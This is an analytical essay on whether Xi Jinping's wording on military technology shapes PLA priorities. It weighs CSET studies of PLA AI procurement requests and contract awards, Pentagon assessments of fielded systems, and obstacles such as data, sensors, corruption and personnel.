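AI could ease this conflict or make it worse. A commander in Beijing with a detailed live picture of the battlefield may see less need to trust a brigade commander, which would suit a Party that worries about loyalty. But if an enemy cuts the network, the brigade needs officers who are used to acting without permission. The loyalty objection is a reason to expect that the PLA will prefer uses of AI that strengthen control from the top, even where looser control would work better in combat. It does not show that Xi is insincere about technology.

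### Whether the wording changes anything

A more cynical reading is that slogans justify spending the leadership has already decided on. The chronology gives this some support, since weapons research and organisational changes were under way before Xi's 2017 formulation and did not depend on it. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing began a programme known as 995, which Cheung credits with starting work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems and stealth fighters. Liu's commission began reporting directly to the CMC in early 2016, about a year and a half before Xi spoke to the academies. In an interview with GlobalNET, Kania described Chinese military research as a "diversified portfolio" that has survived changes of leader.

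The usual reply is that repeated wording from the top affects careers, funding and training even when it did not start the policy. The evidence is best for training. Exovera (2025) reports that Xi has personally launched the training year since 2018 with an order that names points of focus, so a phrase in that order reaches every unit as commanders plan their year. Repetition can also make a phrase familiar. In July 2021, PLA Daily wrote that "innovation-driven" had gone from a new expression to one that everybody knew after Xi had used it repeatedly for several years.

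Researchers also respond to new wording. The South China Morning Post was reporting on the Study Times series about new-quality combat forces by April 2024, only a month after Xi called for them.

But besides technology, the 2021 training order asked for realistic conditions, high readiness and better joint command, all of which an officer could pursue while doing very little about AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *The People’s Liberation Army Attempts to Jump Start Training Reforms* places the order among several measures to revive unit training and military education that had fallen behind. Exovera notes that in December 2023 the PLA's training department was still telling readers of PLA Daily to follow the "basic logic" of generating combat power from basic training.

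On careers, Cheung describes a five-year plan that the PLA's ground force drew up in 2018 to create 100 innovation teams, develop 1,000 promising scientists and technical specialists, and support another 10,000 troops in technical jobs such as equipment maintenance. That is a real change in what the army rewards, and it came soon after the Party Congress. But it also fits Xi's many other remarks on talent, so the 2017 sentence explains at most part of the change. The case for an effect on funding is weaker still. It would require evidence that particular projects gained money after the phrase appeared and would not have gained it otherwise, and the PLA does not publish budgets in that much detail.

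Translation causes a different problem, because an English version can make a Chinese text sound more definite than it is. Liu's slogan for the PLA about overtaking on the bend (弯道超车) appears as "turn sharply to surpass" in Kania's 2018 brief and as "change paradigms" in the Canadian publication. Neither rendering is dishonest, since the image is awkward in English, but the second suggests a far larger ambition and could mislead an analyst who saw only that version.

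Xi's July 2026 speech underwent a similar change. ThePrint's *Enhance use of AI to develop ‘intelligent military’* (2026), an Indian news agency report, opens with Xi calling on the forces to enhance their use of AI as part of a drive to develop an "intelligent military system". It replaces Xinhua's "unmanned intelligent technologies" with AI and leaves "gradually" out of the headline and opening sentence. The report is a reasonable summary, but it sounds more urgent than the original and focuses more on AI.

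### The arms-race argument

Analysts in the United States use these readings in arguments about competition. They usually reason from what Chinese leaders say to what those leaders intend, then to what the PLA will soon be able to do, and finally to what Washington should build. *China's Ambitions for AI-Driven Future Warfare* (Bassler and Noon, 2022) begins with Xi's remarks on a "fourth industrial revolution" and soon describes the PLA as "racing to integrate futuristic technologies".

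Noon and Bassler are more cautious in another article, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. They write that China believes it is racing towards dominance but may only be stumbling along a path like the one the American military took after the Cold War. They conclude that studying the PLA's plans can spur American preparations "regardless of China's actual progress".

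The recommendation is partly defensible, because weapons take years to develop and a planner who waits for proof of a rival's success may be too late. But if it holds whatever China achieves, evidence about China cannot help decide how much to spend or how fast to move. Lee, in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), reports that most Chinese and many foreign analysts think the PLA is far from revolutionary uses of AI. That assessment is three years old and the field moves fast, but an argument about a race should at least depend on whether the assessment is still right.

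Chinese analysts read American announcements in much the same way. The Government of Canada publication quotes a Chinese assessment that the Third Offset Strategy was aimed at an "imaginary enemy" and likely to raise the risk of a military crisis. Xiao Tianliang, then vice-commandant of the PLA's National Defense University, concluded that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in disruptive technology would seize the decisive opportunity. The Hoover essay finds that American initiatives "evidently intensified" China's own efforts. Each side has treated the other's stated ambitions as a reason to move faster, and this can start an arms race before either has a working weapon.

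Xi's sentence can add only a little to this argument. It is good evidence that he wants officers to treat science and technology as central to their profession, but it does not mention the United States or a deadline, and it would suit his purposes just as well if the PLA were twenty years behind. Coverage of the January 2021 order shows how readily others bring in the United States. The Asia Business Daily's *Amid US-China Tensions, President Xi Jinping Orders Full Military Training Mobilization* discussed the order alongside the leadership's new modernization goal for 2027, and reported that observers saw the modernization drive as a determination not to fall behind the United States. That may well be right, but the support for it comes from the goal and the tensions of the time rather than from Xi's sentence.

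The more persuasive warnings rest on other evidence. Cheung argues that China could catch up in strategic technology sooner than expected. He cites about two dozen state-led research consortia, American cuts in research funding, and Chinese media reviews that counted 35 critical technologies under foreign control in 2018 but only 14 in 2023. He recommends that Washington create a cabinet-level department for science and technology.

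## Does the PLA's conduct match the phrase?

An army that treats AI as a priority has to divert senior posts, money, training time and room in its units from other uses. A new research centre is somewhat better evidence of this than a speech, because it needs a budget and a director. A contract is better still, because the PLA has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay. Regular use in exercises means that commanders have made time for a system. The best evidence would be equipment that ordinary units rely on under realistic conditions, but public sources have the least information about this.

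Xi's reorganization of the military gave two research bodies their present form. According to CSET, Liu Guozhi's Science and Technology Commission used to be part of the armaments department and is now a separate body under the CMC. The Academy of Military Science was ordered to combine emerging technologies with new operational concepts, and since 2018 it has had an AI research centre within its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. These changes brought advocates of new technology closer to the high command and put AI researchers in the same academy as the theorists of future war.

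The PLA can also dissolve its institutions. The same reforms created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, which the PLA replaced with three smaller forces in April 2024. According to the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the cyber units were probably still dealing with the effects of the reorganization.

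### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In these notices, the PLA describes what it wants to buy and invites bids. The three CSET researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and mostly leaves out robots, autonomous vehicles and chips.

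Many of the requests are for software to help commanders make decisions. Some systems would forecast unrest or political tension abroad from news, social media and business data. Others would coordinate forces, and one of these would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want such tools partly because its leaders do not trust their officers' judgment.

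The targeting requests resemble the hunt for a mobile missile launcher described earlier. The PLA wants software that combines satellite, drone and ground data, removes clutter from the picture and helps a missile tell its target from the background. At sea, it wants to recognize submarines from sonar data and to map the ocean's normal noise and temperature so that anything unusual stands out. This would address a known PLA weakness, since American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones.

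Other requests have little to do with striking targets. One describes a library of faked video, audio and images that draws on material in at least ten languages. Another, for base security, lists over 1,000 cameras and over 250 drones. A third is for a tool that would search phones, possibly those of the PLA's own soldiers, for signs of gambling.

Many of the projects have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and does not expect all of them to succeed. The requests do not show whether any firm delivered a working product or whether a unit adopted it. The set also excludes classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons systems.

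The figure of 9,000 also needs some care, because "AI-related" includes data collection and hardware that might support AI. The researchers included doubtful cases in space and cyber operations, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics. They give no totals by function, because many requests are vague or cover several tasks. They also withhold references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the classification. The requests are still much better evidence than a speech, because somebody in the PLA had to work out what the system should do and find money for it.

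### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Of the 1,560 organizations that won contracts, it categorized only the 338 that won two or more. The table gives the paper's figures for this group, with percentages calculated from them.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Contracts | Share of contracts | Disclosed value | Share of value |
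| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |

The number of contracts for state firms is an estimate based on the total value of their contracts, their average contract value and the share of their notices that give no price.

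Private firms won the most contracts, but state firms won most of the money. State firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military radars, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, won 20, the most of any private firm.

"Private" is a loose description, since McFaul and colleagues relied on firms' own accounts of their ownership and expect many to have indirect ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold the Rocket Force the TB-001 combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a non-state firm supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. But the company's founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and provincial governments invested in the company.

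Nearly half of the contracts in the research category went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with long-standing military ties. Civilian universities also did applied military work. Tsinghua won a contract for software to generate virtual targets for drones, and East China Normal University won one to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

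The 2,090 notices that state a price total $535.5 million over two years, while the Department of War puts China's announced defence budget for 2024 alone at about $231 billion. The contracts come to roughly a tenth of one percent of announced spending. True AI spending must be higher, since the set leaves out classified work and lacks some notices from early 2023. A 2021 CSET study estimated that the PLA was spending about as much on AI as the US military.

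The PLA also published about a fifth more AI-related award notices from May to December 2024 (1,249) than in the same months of 2023 (1,039), and their value rose by 12.5 percent. But without figures for the PLA's other contracts, it is impossible to tell whether AI was gaining a larger share of the budget or the PLA was just publishing more notices.

### Obstacles then and now

Chinese experts were worried about military AI just before this buying began. CSET's study of roadblocks draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Their main concerns were:

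- collecting, managing and analysing military data
- building high-end sensors
- keeping communications working in an intense war
- protecting networks from attack
- setting military standards, and testing systems properly
- making AI trustworthy enough to use in combat

Sam Bresnick, who wrote the study and worked on both procurement studies, counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may think the existing ones are quite good. The articles also predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are best read as a record of what worried Chinese specialists at the time.

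The PLA has been paying for solutions to its data problems. A research institute in Nanjing won a $5.1 million contract in 2023 or 2024 to build a system for gathering and using large military datasets. Zhang Xicheng's warning about "technological ornaments" suggests that the problems remained in November 2026.

Sensors have improved more visibly. According to the Department of War, China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance by the end of 2024, including 67 launched that year. The many requests for sonar and ocean data suggest that the PLA still sees a gap in its sensing at sea.

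In communications and network security, the PLA has a new Information Support Force to run its networks, and China has begun launching large constellations of communications satellites. Probasco and colleagues also found requests for links between drone swarms, protection against jamming, and network decoys to lure intruders. None of this shows how well the networks would work against a capable enemy.

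The evidence on standards and testing is thinner, with signs of effort but no results to judge. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in systems that learn by trial and error, the kind of work testers would need. The Department of War says the PLA wants simulations that can measure its forces against its own written standards.

Trust may be the hardest problem to solve with money. The Chinese authors feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or hit friendly troops. American researchers worry that the PLA could rely on such systems too much. An army that doubts its officers has a reason to rely on software, even if its experts distrust the software. *China's Sweeping Ambitions for Building World-Class Military Power* (Frohman and Rausch, 2025) summarizes work by Meia Nouwens, who finds that overreliance on automated decisions raises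 the risk of miscalculation in a conflict.

The US Department of War judged that limited access to high-performance AI chips still constrained China's AI sector in 2024, but it described several ways around the limits. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The PLA has asked suppliers for American-designed chips and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

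### What has reached the force

The Pentagon report published in December 2025, which covers events up to about May of that year, contains the most direct public assessment of fielded AI. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, Chinese firms displayed launchers for drone swarms and a model of a fighter meant to control accompanying drones. The Department of War judged the AI features to be either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems China was developing generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

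The evidence of use is firmer in cyber operations, where hackers linked to the Chinese state have used AI for reconnaissance and to help trick people into giving them access. AI and unmanned systems also appear more often in PLA exercises. In October 2024 a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance for the first time in an exercise aimed at Taiwan, although this does not show how much of the work AI did.

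Faster targeting also depends on assessing damage quickly. The Department of War expects that in a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would struggle to do this in time to recommend a second strike, because the services would have to coordinate closely. In the launcher example, damage assessment is the step where the drone sends back its pictures. Only a few of the targeting requests that CSET read concern this step, so the PLA seems to have put much more effort into finding targets than into checking whether it has hit them.

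Corruption makes it harder to trust what the PLA buys. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, probably over corruption in his earlier job running weapons procurement. By early 2025, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Central Committee at the 2022 Party Congress had been removed or put under investigation, along with at least 26 current or former managers at state arms suppliers. The Department of War links corruption to missile silos with malfunctioning lids. He Weidong, then a vice-chair of the CMC, complained in March 2024 of poor equipment and false reports to the leadership, and a year later he too was apparently in detention. False reports are a particular problem for AI, because a commander may not be able to tell that a system was trained on bad data or that its test results are invented.

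Personnel may limit the PLA more than equipment does. The PLA tries to recruit science and engineering graduates, but civilian employers often pay them better. Frohman and Rausch report Eric Hundman's finding that the PLA does not train officers adequately to use new technologies, and they describe some teaching at its academies as outdated or irrelevant. Senior leaders use the slogan "five incapables" for officers who cannot do basic things such as judge a situation or make an operational decision. They also talk of a "peace disease", since the PLA has not fought for decades. This lack of combat experience probably affects software too, because developers have no recent Chinese combat data to train it on and must rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

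These assessors all have some reason to emphasize Chinese progress, so their evidence of weakness deserves extra weight. The Department of War plans for a possible war with China and seeks money to prepare for it. A group from US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight that war, co-hosted the conference behind Frohman and Rausch's volume. CSET's researchers use their findings to argue for keeping American export controls on chips. But the preface to the Pentagon report describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in many years, and an administration that wants to preserve them may prefer a calmer account.

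Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, identifies the report's main theme as simultaneous disruption and progress. The Department of War found it difficult to judge how far the removals had set back the PLA's goals for 2027.

### Priority, effectiveness and cause

The PLA's purchases and planning give good support to the claim that it gives AI priority. Since 2021 PLA writers have discussed a "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare, which depends on AI and big data to find weak points in an enemy's forces. But AI competes with other expensive programmes. The Department of War expects China to go from just over 600 nuclear warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030, and reports that China's navy aims to go from three aircraft carriers to nine by 2035. None of the evidence on AI shows that it ranks above these programmes.

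Whether the PLA fields AI effectively is much less certain. Frohman and Rausch don't list military AI among the areas in which they consider the PLA already world-class, including large warships, conventional missiles and cyber warfare. But most of the evidence is at least eighteen months old, and a prototype with a six-month deadline in 2024 could be standard equipment by now. Large repeat orders would be a good sign that a system worked, as would exercise results comparing units with and without AI, though the PLA is unlikely to publish such results.

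This evidence does not show that Xi's formulation caused either the priority or the results. The procurement records begin in January 2023, more than five years after he used the phrase, so they cannot be compared with procurement from before it. McFaul and colleagues cannot say whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers, even though that policy came with procurement reforms and a Party commission to run it. The effect of a single sentence would be harder to isolate. A tender that cited the phrase as its justification would be some evidence of an effect, but none of the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote does so. When they link the requests to an earlier official statement, it is the State Council's AI plan of July 2017.
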